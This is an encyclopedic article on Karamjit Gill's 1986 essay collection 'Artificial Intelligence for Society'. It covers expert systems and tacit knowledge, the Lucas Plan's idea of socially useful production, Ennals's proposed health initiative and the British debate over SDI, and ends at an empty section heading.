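# Artificial Intelligence for Society (1986), edited by Karamjit S. Gill

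## What was the book, where did it come from, and who wrote it?

*Artificial Intelligence for Society* (1986) is a collection of essays on the social uses of artificial intelligence and the responsibilities that come with them. Its editor was Karamjit S. Gill of Brighton Polytechnic, on the south coast of England, who launched the journal *AI & Society* in 1987. John Wiley & Sons published the book in Chichester and New York. A trade listing from the time gives its length as 280 pages and its price as $34.95.

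Wiley aimed the book at general readers. Booksellers still list it with a short description, almost certainly the publisher's own, according to which acknowledged experts wrote the essays in a non-technical way. The description gives the complaint behind the collection as "the relative neglect in focusing their applications on the problems of technological society", where "their" refers to AI and information technology. The contributors were meant to respond with practical experience and "socially useful solutions". Because it was written to sell the book, the description is weak evidence of what the 280 pages contain, but it does establish the intended audience and the complaint.

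### What "artificial intelligence" meant in 1986

A British reader of the book in 1986 would probably have connected its title with expert systems, which are programs that apply rules and facts taken from human specialists to give advice in a narrow field. UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, treated expert systems as a branch of AI.

The field was wider than that, and its boundaries were vague. Wiley's other AI titles covered machine translation, pattern recognition and programming languages, and half a dozen were about expert systems, including a guide to building your own. In *The Relevance of the Social Sciences to Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1986), Mirko Popovic, a librarianship student at Sheffield, reviewed the literature, starting from the flexibility of the word "intelligence", and found that descriptions of the state of the art varied widely.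 One joke from the 1980s defined AI as "those bits of Computer Science which do not quite work yet"; the founding editors of *AI & Society* repeat it in *A tribute to Richard Ennals* (2025).

Expert systems worked, within limits, and how they worked matters for the arguments of Gill's contributors. Donald Michie, one of the founders of AI research in Britain, explained them to a meeting of the Science and Religion Forum in Canterbury in April 1984. Michie (1985) writes in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* that an expert system has a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base includes rules, each of which pairs a situation with an action. The inference engine is the program that decides which rule to use. It consults a "database", by which Michie means a running record of the current problem.

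The engine works in cycles. In each cycle, it finds every rule whose "if" part matches the record, picks one by some tie-breaking criterion, and carries out that rule's action. The action might be a question, a piece of advice or a movement of a robot arm, and it may change the record. What the engine does next depends on which rules match, rather than on the order of the instructions as in a conventional program of the time.

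Suppose a driver types into a car-repair program that the engine will not turn over, and the program adds this fact to the record. One of its rules is to ask whether the headlights are dim if the engine will not turn over and the state of the headlights is unknown. The rule matches, so the program asks. The driver answers yes, and the program adds the answer to the record. On the next cycle a different rule matches, which is to advise charging the battery if the engine will not turn over and the headlights are dim. If the driver asks why, the program displays the two rules in the order it used them.

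Michie considered that last step essential. He said that a program that made good decisions without being able to explain them in terms a human specialist would recognise might be very valuable, but was some other kind of software. He conceded that printing out a chain of rules was a rather trivial sort of explanation, but thought it quite effective.

Getting the rules was the hard part, because once someone had stated them, ordinary programming could do the rest. Knowledge engineering is the work of drawing out a specialist's knowledge and writing it in a form an expert system can use. In the standard American practice, a computer scientist interviewed a specialist, such as a chemist or a doctor, and tried to turn their expertise into explicit rules. Michie called this turning "know-how" into "say-how".

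Specialists were surprisingly confident that they could put them into words, but the results were poor. The craft had existed for nearly ten years, and Michie thought no more than ten systems were actually earning money. Edward Feigenbaum, an American pioneer of the technique, had already called the trouble the bottleneck problem of applied AI in 1977.

After testing, Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh concluded that the more complex a skill was, the larger the part of it that even the expert could not access. This inaccessible part appeared at surprisingly low levels of complexity. Engineers therefore could not capture all expertise simply by working slowly, as they might have if every skill had been equally hard to convey. Philosophers call the inaccessible part tacit knowledge, which is knowledge shown in skilled practice that its holder cannot fully put into words.

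Michie pointed out that master craftsmen usually teach apprentices through a well-chosen series of examples rather than by reciting rules, and he concluded that a computer might also learn from examples. The Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan had developed an algorithm, ID3, that does this. It takes cases that somebody has already classified, each described by the same list of attributes, and produces a decision tree, a branching series of questions that sorts new cases.

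His best evidence came from an earlier soybean experiment at the University of Illinois that used a different program. Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, worked with computer scientists to write rules for telling nineteen soybean diseases apart, which correctly diagnosed 83% of 376 new cases. The program derived its own rules from 307 diagnosed cases and got all but one of the same 376 right. Jacobsen revised his rules and improved their accuracy to 93%, then gave up and adopted the program's rules as his own reference material.

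The result is striking, but the conditions favored the method. Every training case came with a confirmed diagnosis and values for 35 descriptors, which someone who knew soybeans had to choose. Michie acknowledged that he knew of no source except the specialist for what to measure. He also had a stake in the method, since his laboratory had extended ID3 and a commercial version ran on the IBM Personal Computer. Still, his view matters to the history of Gill's book because, two years before it came out, Michie, a leading British builder of expert systems, was conceding to a lay audience that the usual way of moving knowledge from people into machines failed on the more complex skills.

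### The work at Brighton

Gill came to the same problem from education and the arts. In 1981 he started the Computer-Aided Animated Arts Theatre (CAAAT), a project to design interactive tools for children with learning difficulties. It combined art, language and performance with robotics and computer speech, an odd mix for the period. The technology had to fit the children's needs. At a summer school at the University of Sussex that year, Gill came across *Architect or Bee?*, a critique of automation by the engineer Mike Cooley.

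The theatre project became the basis for a research centre, which Gill called the SEAKE Centre, for Social and Educational Applications of Knowledge Engineering. Knowledge engineers were mostly working on problems such as medical diagnosis and faults in complex equipment. The Brighton group proposed to use the same techniques in schools and social life.

The centre ran a series of annual workshops and conferences under the title "Artificial Intelligence for Society", and the first took place in Brighton in 1983. Michael Dummett, the Oxford philosopher of logic and language, chaired it. Gill (2016), in *Architect or Bee?*, an editorial in honour of Cooley, names a dozen of the people who came. Among them were:

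- Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI and cognitive science at Sussex
- Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh
- Massimo Negrotti and Achille Ardigò, two Italian sociologists
- Ajit Narayanan, who co-edited a collection on the human effects of AI
- David Smith, who led a research network on computers in education
- Richard Ennals, a specialist in advanced computing
- Swasti Mitter, an economist

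The conference brought together technical researchers, philosophers and social scientists. Gill's details call for some caution because he was writing 33 years later about colleagues who went on to join the boards of his journal, and he picked out the names that mattered to that later story. He also calls the host the University of Brighton, a name the polytechnic took only in 1992. Still, there is little reason to doubt that the conference took place in 1983 or that Dummett chaired it.

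### Did the chapters come from the 1983 conference?

Gill describes the book as "based on the proceedings of the 1983 conference with the same title", but at most some of its chapters come from that conference. In Ennals (2020), *A strategic health initiative*, a column written at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, Ennals recalls that his own chapter began as a proposal he outlined in September 1985, at a Brighton conference called "Artificial Intelligence for Society".

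Ennals was also writing many years later, but he is the better witness on this point because he was recalling his own paper and gives the month. The editors' tribute to him repeats the 1985 date, but its wording is so close to his column that it can hardly count as separate confirmation.

The two accounts are easy to reconcile. The conferences were annual and kept the same name, and the book came out three years after the first one. Gill most likely began with papers from 1983 and added later work as the series went on. He spent 1985–86 on sabbatical at the Greater London Enterprise Board, where Cooley was a director, so he may well have finished the editing there. We do not know how many chapters date from each meeting. The book therefore cannot serve as a record of what people thought in 1983, and at least one chapter belongs to the political arguments of 1985.

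### The contributors

Two chapters have confirmed authors. Gill wrote "The Knowledge-Based Machine: Issues of Knowledge Transfer", on pages 7 to 17. Knowledge transfer is the passing of knowledge between people, or between people and machines, including what is lost or changed on the way. As its title indicates, the chapter takes up the transfer of knowledge from specialist to program, which Michie had found to be a bottleneck. Its place near the front suggests that Gill meant it to frame the later chapters.

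Ennals wrote the other. He had read philosophy at Cambridge, where he immersed himself in Wittgenstein's later work. In 1985 he was dividing his time between Imperial College London and the Alvey Directorate, which ran the British government's research programme in advanced computing. In his chapter, he called for a national programme to apply computing and medical science to health care. Ennals (2001) lists it as "A Strategic Health Initiative" in *Socially useful networking*, while his 2020 column gives a longer version of the title, beginning "A way forward for advanced information technology".

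The short title is a play on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme that the United States announced in 1983. Ennals published the proposal for the health programme again in the same year, in his own book about missile defence, *Star Wars: A Question of Initiative*, also from Wiley.

These two authors are probably a small minority of the contributors. If Gill's eleven-page chapter was typical, the 280-page book had room for about two dozen chapters, though others may have been much longer. The library record for *Artificial intelligence for society* (1986) lists only Gill, and the publisher's description mentions contributors without identifying any. Boden, Bundy, Negrotti, Ardigò, Narayanan and Smith, who were on the 1983 guest list, are all plausible authors, but no citation has confirmed a chapter by any of them. Even Ennals's chapter came out of a different conference,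 though by Gill's account he was at the 1983 meeting.

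## Why did the book treat AI as a social and cultural question?

Gill's book grew out of the complaint that too few people were applying AI to the problems of technological society. This was also a claim about duty. According to the publisher's description, progress in AI and information technology had created "social, educational, economic, cultural, and moral responsibilities". This implies that people who build or fund AI are responsible for the problems they neglect as well as for any harm they cause.

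The complaint was partly fair. Robert Trappl, who worked on medical AI at the University of Vienna, edited *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (1986). In it, he reports that the US Department of Defense had requested hundreds of millions of dollars for military research, mostly in AI, and that more and more AI researchers were working for defence agencies. But medicine had also been one of AI's main areas of application since the early 1970s. Few of the medical programs had reached patients, and Trappl names only three in regular use, for lung function, blood-protein tests and cancer chemotherapy.

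More money might have solved only part of the problem. The cultural part of the argument concerned knowledge transfer, since it was unclear how much of a specialist's knowledge could be put into a program and still be useful elsewhere. The description links this to the "universality of human knowledge and human needs".

### What a program needs from people

Gill's own chapter was about knowledge transfer, and the titles of his other writings from around that time give a rough idea of his direction. In 1984 he contributed "Crisis and Creation: Computers and Human Future" to a collection on the human effects of AI. In 1988 Göranzon and Josefson, two Swedish researchers on skill and working life, included his essay "Artificial Intelligence and Social Action: Education and Training" in *Knowledge, Skill and Artificial Intelligence*. It came straight after an essay called "Can Skills be Transferable?",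 and the first main part of the volume covered tacit knowledge and apprenticeship. By then Gill was clearly among people who thought tacit knowledge was a central problem for AI. This is only weak evidence of what he argued in 1986, and the steps of the argument are easier to document from other people's work.

A rule-based program can match only conditions that somebody has named in advance, so a specialist has to say which features of a case matter, what counts as having each one, and what to do about each combination. When the program is in use, somebody has to look at each case and describe it in those terms.

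Describing a problem to a computer takes skill that is easy to overlook. Trappl reprints a consultation with MYCIN, a program for diagnosing and treating infectious diseases. The user tells MYCIN whether an organism from the patient's blood is a rod or a coccus, how it stained, whether it grew without air, and where the infection probably entered the body ("the gastrointestinal tract"). MYCIN then recommends two antibiotics, with doses to the milligram. That advice could be no better than the user's answers, which depended on somebody taking the blood, reading the slide and forming a suspicion about how the infection got in.

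So an expert system depends on the skill of both the specialists whose knowledge it contains and the people who use it. Michie's laboratory had found that specialists could not put all of their skill into words. Users' skill depends on training and surroundings that the program does not supply. For example, a hospital with no laboratory to culture blood cannot answer MYCIN's questions, however sound the program's rules are.

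If medical knowledge is the same everywhere, a program made in one hospital will work in another, and the only obstacles are price and equipment. But some of that knowledge may be specific to a hospital's staff, its instruments and the way its patients describe pain. A copy of the program would then include the rules without this local knowledge.

The same goes for needs. An engineer who cannot assume that everybody needs the same things has to ask people what they need before choosing a problem, and probably has to involve them in the design, as Gill had tried to do when fitting his theatre project to children with learning difficulties.

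The description lists universality among the book's issues but doesn't show where the contributors stood. They could hardly have denied it outright, because Ennals's call for a national health programme makes sense only if much medical knowledge applies from place to place, and "socially useful" means little unless people share at least some needs.

Janet Vaux, whom Gill lists among the founders of *AI & Society*, later argued against the strong version of universality. In *Social and Epistemological Bases of Technology Transfer*, Vaux (1999) rejects the idea that technology passes between groups as neutral units of information. She argues that people always interpret knowledge in their own local terms, whether the transfer succeeds or fails. Her evidence is about how people in AI described their field to different audiences, so it can't show whether a medical rule from one hospital works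 in another. But it suggests that local interpretation is normal and that better engineering would not remove it.

### An illustration: the nurse and the rule

Suppose a specialist in the care of old people gives a knowledge engineer this rule: if the patient is over 75, became confused within the last two days, and has a temperature above 38°C, then suspect an infection and call a doctor.

A care assistant on her first night shift can use the rule. She types in answers to the program's three questions and gets the advice to call a doctor. Without the program, she might have put the confusion down to old age and carried on with her round. The program applies the rule the same way at any hour, and a thousand care homes can use it for the cost of copying it.

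Now suppose an experienced nurse does the round instead. The first patient has become confused but has no fever, so the rule does not match. The nurse calls the doctor anyway, because she has seen old people with serious infections and normal temperatures. The second patient has a fever and is giving strange answers, which the assistant had entered as confusion. The nurse notices that his hearing aid is on the table. Once he puts it in, he makes sense, though someone still needs to look into the fever. The third patient has no fever and answers every question correctly. The nurse has known her for six years and is worried, because this patient normally complains as soon as anyone comes in, and today she is agreeing with everything.

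A knowledge engineer could capture some of this by adding a rule for confusion without fever and having the program ask whether the patient can hear. The third patient is harder, because the program can ask "Has her behaviour changed?" but only somebody who knows her can answer.

Adding rules does not remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to judge whether the words in a rule fit the patient. A further rule for making that judgement would also contain words whose fit somebody has to judge. Wittgenstein had made this point about rules in general in his later work.

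### The case for writing knowledge down

Knowledge engineers reasonably replied that for many people the alternative to a program is no specialist at all. The assistant on the night shift, for example, works without the nurse.

The American AI researcher Mark Stefik made a broad version of this case in *The Next Knowledge Medium* (1986). He thought AI's larger opportunity might be an interactive medium for knowledge, alongside the familiar goal of an autonomous thinking machine. He had in mind a network with partly automated services for producing, distributing and using knowledge.

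Trappl expected something similar in medicine, predicting that within about five years patients would have medical expert systems on their own personal computers. One self-care book had sold 1.5 million copies. He thought expert systems would be much better than such books, which start from a single main symptom and cannot take the analysis far.

There was also evidence that the programs were good. Trappl cites statistical studies of four medical systems, including MYCIN, in which evaluators accepted about 80% of the programs' diagnostic behaviour, about as often as they agreed with one another. This is an impressive result for the programs' reasoning, but it doesn't show how well an untrained user would have gathered the findings.

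Writing knowledge down can also help the specialists themselves. *Technology transfer and the evolution of knowledge engineering*, a 1987 editorial in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, says that one of the great potential benefits of these systems is that they make people write down what they had left tacit and unquestioned. On this view, leaving knowledge tacit can be a fault, because nobody can check an unstated habit. Michie's soybean example supports this, since the plant pathologist learned how much his rules missed only because he had written them down and someone had tested them.

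The editorial's writer concedes that there had been little progress in medicine and law, the subjects that mattered most. By progress he means new theories of what doctors and lawyers know. He finds some hope in the growing number of small expert systems, which Feigenbaum had called "rabbits" to distinguish them from the American "buffalo". Low prices mattered to anyone who hoped to spread expertise widely, and in 1983 a typical European package for building expert systems cost a few hundred dollars, compared with thousands or tens of thousands in the United States.

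The tacit-knowledge argument answers only part of this. It shows that copying an expert's rules does not copy all of the expertise, so anyone who sends expert systems to places without specialists also has to train people to use them with judgement. It does not show that explicit rules are useless, and it gives no reason to protect a bad habit from inspection.

It is also a reason to worry about the specialists. If an employer thinks the program contains all of an experienced nurse's skill, no new nurses will be trained to that level, and eventually no one will be able to notice when the program's rules are wrong.

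At least one prominent knowledge engineer, Gaines, accepted much of this. In *Positive Feedback Processes Underlying the Formation of Expertise*, he concedes that the field did not understand well how expertise forms, and he treats its transfer as a social process. In his model, chance plays a large part in who becomes an expert, because social mechanisms give some people more access to knowledge and then amplify their lead. If he is right, many people lack expertise because of bad luck rather than inability, which strengthens the case for spreading it. But in his model expertise also comes from a long history of access to knowledge, which a list of rules does not supply.

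The disagreement continued after enthusiasm for expert systems faded. Satinder P. Gill (2023), of the Centre for Music and Science at Cambridge, objects that tacit knowledge was recast in this period as a "bottleneck" when it was an important quality. Feigenbaum's word makes sense if the goal is to finish the program, but it poorly describes what the nurse knows about her third patient.

### Forecasting AI and choosing what to build

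Trappl's collection is the closest thing to a companion volume for Gill's. It appeared the same year on nearly the same subject, and Margaret Boden, who had attended the 1983 Brighton conference, wrote one of its chapters. Trappl had become worried about the possible effects of research in his own field and persuaded the Austrian science ministry to support a study. He wanted to avoid potential damage and encourage AI that was "socially helpful and economically useful".

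Trappl invited twelve leading AI researchers from both sides of the Iron Curtain. He asked them what results they expected in the next ten years and how these would affect science, technology, society and the economy. He invited only AI researchers because he wanted a detailed discussion among people with a shared background, though he knew this risked leaving things out. He planned to bring in sociologists, political scientists and decision makers at a later conference.

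These questions mostly call for forecasts, which make up much of Trappl's overview chapter. He estimates how AI will affect the sciences, technology, the military, economics, society, culture and politics. On employment, he cites a projection by the economists Leontief and Duchin that rapid diffusion of technology could eliminate 20 million jobs, or 11% of the total, by 2000. His contributors disagreed. Makoto Nagao, writing from Japan, expected intelligent systems to create many more jobs than they destroyed. Boden expected traditional manufacturing and clerical work to shrink drastically and was unsure whether enough new jobs would follow. Nils Nilsson, an American, asked what was so bad about unemployment if people had another source of income.

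According to the publisher, Gill's contributors would offer solutions to social problems. In nursing, for example, a forecaster asks how many nurses an expert system will displace, while someone following Gill's approach asks what nurses and patients lack and whether a program would help. Publishers tend to promise solutions when describing a book, so the two books may have differed less than this contrast suggests.

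Popovic, writing in September 1986, thought the effects of AI were the wrong place for social scientists to start. He complained that people often saw the social sciences as concerned only with what AI does, and not with how it comes about. He concluded that social scientists could not even assess the effects unless they also worked on the fundamental problems of how to acquire knowledge from experts, how to represent it and how a program should explain itself. By that standard, Trappl was bringing in the sociologists too late, whereas Gill had invited them in 1983.

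Still, the two projects had a lot in common. Trappl also raised the question of what to build, by asking his contributors which areas of AI research they would support and why. His discussion of working life is close to Gill's and Cooley's concerns. He retells a story from the engineer Howard Rosenbrock, later one of the founders of *AI & Society*, about a factory that made light bulbs almost automatically. One woman there used tweezers to place a short length of aluminium wire inside a coil every four and a half seconds. The specialist who had automated the plant explained that a universal robot would have many abilities, and the job might need only one.

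Trappl also describes an American car-parts manufacturer that put computers into two plants. In one, workers switched off faulty machines and called a repairman, and the machines stood idle at least half the time. In the other, the company paid workers more and trained them to program and maintain their own machines, which were down only 3% of the time. This is a second-hand account, and the plants may have differed in other ways. But if it is even roughly right, the effects of the technology depended heavily on how the managers chose to use it, and forecasts that leave out such choices are of little use.

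Trappl drew a similar conclusion. He ended his overview with a list of factors that would shape AI's effects, beginning with the responsibility of researchers. He thought they should consider a project's likely effects before starting it and be prepared to stop. He also proposed three joint projects for the United States and the Soviet Union, including an expert system to help handle international crises, and asked whether they were not worth the cost of a single missile. Ennals's health initiative was based on the same idea, that governments could put the techniques they were funding for defence to better use.

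## What did the book mean by socially useful AI?

The phrase "socially useful" came from aerospace workers in Britain who were facing redundancy and wanted to use their skills to make products that people needed. Socially useful AI meant applying their idea to artificial intelligence, in fields such as health and education.

### The Lucas Plan

Lucas Aerospace made engine parts, gas turbines and airborne computers. By the early 1970s it had bought several smaller firms and had 17 plants and about 18,000 workers. The workers expected it to start closing plants. Mike Cooley, a senior design engineer there and an active trade unionist, tells the story in his 1981 *Acceptance speech* for the Right Livelihood Award.

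In 1972 Lucas moved to shut an old London plant that employed about 1,500 people. The workers occupied it, but they campaigned only to keep making the same products, and morale sank. On the sixth weekend they left the building empty, and the company sent in a demolition crew. In the discussions that followed, one worker asked why they could not make "socially useful products which will help human beings rather than maim them".

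A committee of shop stewards from all the plants took up the question. It wrote to 180 experts for ideas, and three sent useful replies. The committee then gave the workforce a questionnaire to answer as consumers as well as producers. Anyone who preferred could build a model or talk an idea through instead. The committee received about 150 proposals, including portable kidney machines, solar heating equipment, heat pumps and a vehicle that could run on both roads and railways.

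The workers published their plan in January 1976, after management announced thousands of job cuts. About half of the company's output went to military contracts, as Smith explains in *Socially Useful Production* (2014), and many of its civilian products also depended on public money. The workers argued that the state could spend that money on something better.

Lucas refused, turning down a small cart for children with spina bifida as incompatible with its product range and saying that the heat pumps would not be profitable. According to Cooley, the workers got hold of a secret company report that put the European market for heat pumps at about £1 billion by 1986. He concluded that the managers were protecting their power to decide what the company made. Cooley was not a neutral witness, and a large market doesn't prove that Lucas could have made money in it. But lack of demand is a weak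 explanation for refusing the cart, since a prison for young offenders later made about 500 of them.

Socially useful production, as this idea became known, means choosing products for the human needs they meet. The Lucas workers added that the people who make and use a product should help choose it. Cooley thought this would also improve the engineering. When his colleagues were designing the road-rail vehicle, they asked a skilled worker how thick the axle should be instead of calculating it. He said 35 millimetres, and that thickness worked. Cooley saw this as a use of tacit knowledge. He went on to argue for human-centred systems, meaning technology designed to support human skill and judgement instead of replacing them.

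Cooley's influence on Gill's book is fairly clear. Gill had known his work since 1981, and the publisher's description uses the Lucas workers' phrase. However, no citation lists Cooley as a contributor.

### The Strategic Health Initiative

Ennals's chapter, *A way forward for advanced information technology* (1986, pp. 19–30), is the book's clearest case of applying the idea to AI. According to its abstract, it borrows the rhetoric of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to argue for a major initiative "in defence of human health". The details below come from Ennals's 2020 column, so the wording may differ from that of 1986.

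In the proposal, disease is the enemy and medical screening is the early-warning system, which was not working. Simple tests existed for many cancers, but the health service did not offer them widely because of the cost. When a test found something, the patient often never heard about it. Ennals argued that computer systems that could manage this information already existed, but nobody had funded them.

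This part of the plan needed hardly any AI, because reminding people to come for a test and sending them the result is mostly record-keeping. Ennals did not seem to mind, since he wanted to combine advanced computing with medical science and social administration, and he started from what the health service lacked.

The case for AI was stronger in medical consultations. Doctors needed help planning treatment and handling several complaints at once. They had to know the official rules on prescribing, the generic substitutes for each drug, and how drugs interact. They also had to explain a diagnosis in terms the patient could follow. If a doctor wanted to add a fourth drug to the three a patient already took, an expert system could check the combination, suggest a permitted substitute if two of the drugs interacted badly, and show its reasons, which the doctor could then put into plain words.

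Ennals also intended the systems for teams working outside hospitals, who would use them to pool what their members knew. Patients would get advice at home on what might be causing a headache or nausea, and on how to avoid heart disease and cancer. He gave this advice the slogan "Protect and survive", after a government pamphlet on nuclear attack that the public had ridiculed. He suggested computers that respond to speech, which a project in the Alvey programme had developed, for intensive care and for people with several disabilities.

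He gave no budget, but he argued that the initiative would save money because a healthier population would lose fewer working days and prevention would cost less than cure. He also expected a better-trained workforce. He thought health information should be free and illness should carry no financial penalty, so the state would presumably have had to pay at the start.

The weakness is that a hospital pays to screen thousands of healthy people this year, while the savings go to employers and future health budgets. Some screening never pays for itself, though it may still be worth doing. Ennals recognised part of the problem, complaining that financial incentives favoured cure over prevention.

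### The dispute over SDI money

In March 1985 the United States invited its allies to join the SDI research. The British government was still negotiating its terms for joining when Ennals outlined his health initiative in Brighton that September.

He was helping to manage Alvey, the programme with the most to lose. It had started in June 1983 with a five-year budget of $630 million, and Stansell, in *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration*, credits it with getting government, universities and competing companies to work together. On 22 November 1985 the Labour MP Chris Smith asked which organisations interested in SDI contracts were also doing Alvey work. According to Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament, the minister, Norman Lamont, declined to say because some of the inquiries were confidential.

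Britain signed the agreement on 6 December. Three days later the defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, told the Commons that British companies and universities could now compete for American contracts. He said the research was relevant to "both defence and civil programmes" and that Britain could not afford it alone. Labour's Denzil Davies asked what had become of the $1.5 billion that the press had promised British industry, and predicted that scientists would leave for Texas and California. Heseltine replied that they would be more likely to leave if Britain stayed out. Hansard (1985) records both speeches.

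Ennals resigned his government posts. According to his author biography on Hubhopper's page for *Creating Collaborative Advantage*, British participation threatened the future of the research he was managing. Presumably the American contracts would have competed for the same researchers, and might have restricted what they could publish.

Many scientists also thought that SDI would not work. The physicist David Caplin, interviewed for Kandiah and Staerck's *The British Response to SDI* (2005), recalls helping to organise a petition against it that collected about 800 signatures. One objection was that the shield would need an enormous program to respond automatically to an attack, and nobody could see how to test it. In June 1986 researchers from Edinburgh University took papers on the feasibility of SDI to defence officials. The government said, in Hansard (1986), that the papers had impressed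 the officials but that its policy had not changed.

The British Computer Society held a meeting in December 1985 on whether computing professionals should take part. Margaret Boden chaired it, and the speakers included Ennals and Bernard Williams, the moral philosopher who was then Provost of King's College, Cambridge. Ennals recalled the episode a few years later in a review of a handbook on AI and professional ethics by Blay Whitby, who had worked at the SEAKE Centre. He wrote that some people used professional ethics as a smokescreen to avoid personal responsibility, while others thought professionals had duties beyond those of ordinary citizens.

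By 1987 Britain had received only about $30 million from SDI, according to Barnaby in *British Research and Star Wars*. That was 2% of the $1.5 billion, a figure he attributes to Heseltine. But Ennals's larger complaint did not depend on SDI, because 52% of the British government's own research spending that year was military.

### From a health programme to a field

According to the publisher's description of *Star Wars* (Ennals, 1986), published in December, Ennals suggested that AI would do more good in fields such as health and education. In July 1987 he named the wider programme in an article in the first issue of *AI & Society*, *Socially useful artificial intelligence*. That title covers the whole field, whereas his chapter in Gill's book had dealt with one public service.

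A program was not socially useful just because it dealt with a subject like health care. In the review of Whitby's handbook, Ennals lists some hard cases for AI professionals, including a financial institution that makes vast profits by disabling the part of a system that explains its advice to the ordinary user. The review dates from about 1989, so it can't be taken as evidence of what the 1986 book meant.

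Suppose a bank's expert system for loans explains its decisions. A customer who is turned down can see which rule counted against her and point out that the bank has her income wrong. If the bank switches the explanations off, the system makes the same decisions, but she has no way to challenge them. Michie had wanted explanations so that specialists could recognise the reasoning, and Ennals also saw them as a question of who had power over whom.

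His other cases include managers who automate in ways that strip workers of their skills, which had been Cooley's complaint, and the question of who is to blame when a medical expert system is defective. He also asked whether commercial secrecy was any different from military secrecy. Most British electronics companies made their profits from the Ministry of Defence, so a researcher who refused military money but took a company's might not have changed much.

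In the same review, Ennals also cites the book among collections that reported case studies of practical work, though he doesn't describe the studies. Gill's theatre project could plausibly be one of them, but no citation links it to a chapter.

### Who decides what is useful?

People need different things, and a factory or a health service cannot make all of them. The Lucas workers responded by asking the people involved, and at its best this worked well. A leading systems designer designed the cart for children with spina bifida. He had to take a clay mould of a five-year-old's back, and Cooley reports that the child's pleasure meant more to the designer than all his abstract military problems.

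This settles how to design a cart, but not whether to make carts or kidney machines. Cooley said that about 3,000 people a year were dying in Britain because they could not get a kidney machine, and that in the Birmingham area doctors let patients under 15 or over 45 "go into decline". The workforce might have voted to put kidney machines first, but they were aerospace workers, and few of them had kidney disease.

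Cooley tended to answer such conflicts by arguing that they were not real. When critics objected that an engine built to last 20 years would put car workers out of a job, he cited a report from the Battelle Institute in Geneva, which found that long-lived cars would create 65% more work, much of it interesting repair work. If the report was right, long-lived cars would benefit both drivers and workers. He had no general rule for resolving real conflicts between such groups.

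Ennals similarly wanted more prevention, but he also objected to hospitals turning patients away from high-technology treatment and leaving intensive care equipment unused. Prevention and treatment compete for the same budget. He replied that the country often had the resources but had failed to organise them, and that it lacked political will. That may have been true of some services in 1985, but even a better-funded health service has to set priorities, and Ennals himself expected doctors to use computers to manage "competing demands" for scarce resources.

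His proposal also gave ordinary people a smaller part than the Lucas Plan had. Patients would receive advice they could understand, but he described no way for them to choose which systems to build. He stressed the decisions of researchers, who would share responsibility for the results if they took no part in deciding how the technology was used. Cooley's committee had first asked experts and got almost nothing from them.

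After the book came out, the founders of *AI & Society* tried to close this gap by starting an AI For Society Club, in which groups would apply AI to social problems. They recall in *A tribute to Richard Ennals* that the specialists and ordinary citizens did not understand each other well enough, which limited what the club could do.

### How could it survive without willing funders?

Cooley argued that the government could pay laid-off workers a full wage to make kidney machines for what it already cost to keep them unemployed. By his figures, a laid-off worker with a couple of dependants cost the state about 60% of the average industrial wage in benefits and another 40% in lost revenue. He put this to the Labour government of the time but failed to persuade it. His calculation leaves out materials and equipment, and it assumes that the worker would not have found another job. Still, it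 was a serious argument in towns where other jobs were scarce.

Ennals relied more on the researchers themselves. He thought that they preferred projects they believed in and that nobody could simply hire them for any purpose. Because their skills were in demand, they could refuse military work, and a health initiative would "tap this supply of idealism". He had acted on this by resigning. But refusing work did not fund an alternative, and he acknowledged in the review that dissidents had to offer one, at least as a prototype, while the people they opposed controlled most of the money.

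Supporters of military research replied that civilian uses would follow anyway. Heseltine had argued along these lines, and in March 1987 a hostile reviewer in *Kirkus Reviews* complained that Ennals's *Star Wars* neglected the spin-offs. Ennals's own proposal gave the argument some support, since he wanted speech recognition for patients and noted that military funding had gone into it. Cooley did not deny that spin-offs occurred, but he objected that they went to the wrong things, such as Concorde, while pensioners died of cold for lack of a simple heating system.

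For a few years the movement had its own funder. The Greater London Council put about £30 million a year into the Greater London Enterprise Board, where Cooley went after Lucas had in effect dismissed him. Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the council in 1986, the year Gill's book came out. Smith concludes that the movement achieved little, essentially because Thatcherism destroyed the coalitions and institutions the movement depended on.

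## How was the book received, and what followed from it?

No review of Gill's book from 1986 to 1988 has been found. The clearest early judgement comes from Ennals, one of its contributors, who reviewed Whitby's handbook on AI and professional ethics in *The Knowledge Engineering Review* in about 1989. He complained that Whitby gave no practical examples of a better way to do AI, and added that the published case studies "do not as yet offer" an alternative synthesis. Gill's collection was one of the four he cited.

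### Ennals's complaint about the case studies

Ennals's verdict is easier to believe because he was criticizing his own side. He had a chapter in Gill's book, and he had co-edited another of the four collections, on AI and interpretation in the humanities, with the archaeologist Jean-Claude Gardin. Göranzon had co-edited the other two.

He thought commercial hype was damaging AI, and he asked whether researchers were engaged in "intellectual prostitution" when a client bought their thoughts and they could no longer develop them freely. He thought dissidents owed their colleagues an alternative they could join while still calling themselves professionals, and that it needed practical examples.

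Ennals did not say what a synthesis would contain, but presumably it would have to answer questions that case studies alone leave open. Suppose one team builds a theatre program for children with learning difficulties, another builds an expert system that helps archaeologists classify their finds, and both projects succeed. A graduate who has just turned down a missile-defence contract still wouldn't know how to pick a problem, how much say to give the users, or who would pay her.

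The publisher had promised buyers of Gill's book "concrete experiences", and Ennals seems to have accepted that it contained some. His own chapter added little of that kind, since it proposed a programme that nobody had built. His words "as yet" also matter, because he was writing only about three years after the book came out.

The nearest thing to an answer came from manufacturing. In 1988 Felix Rauner, Lauge Rasmussen and Martin Corbett published an article on human-centred systems for computer-integrated manufacturing. It is listed in *AI & Society, Volume 2, 1988* on dblp, an online bibliography of computer science. In 1989 Rosenbrock edited a book about a human-centred project in computer-aided design, and the SEAKE Centre held a symposium with a visiting Japanese delegation. According to Gill, the symposium led to a joint European and Japanese programme on "anthropocentric", or human-centred,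 systems.

By the early 1990s, the group had a common idea, some public money and some engineering work. But the idea came largely from Cooley, who had developed it for skilled workers in industry, and it was less clear how to apply it to a hospital or a school.

Ennals's 1991 book, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Institutions*, dealt with organisations. Its reviewer, writing in the *Book Reviews* pages of the same journal in 1993, thought that developers with enough empathy could bridge the gap between themselves and individual users, but that organisations were harder because "we understand surprisingly little" about how they behave. Ennals proposed his health initiative again in 2020, which suggests that nobody had carried it out.

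### Who cited the book

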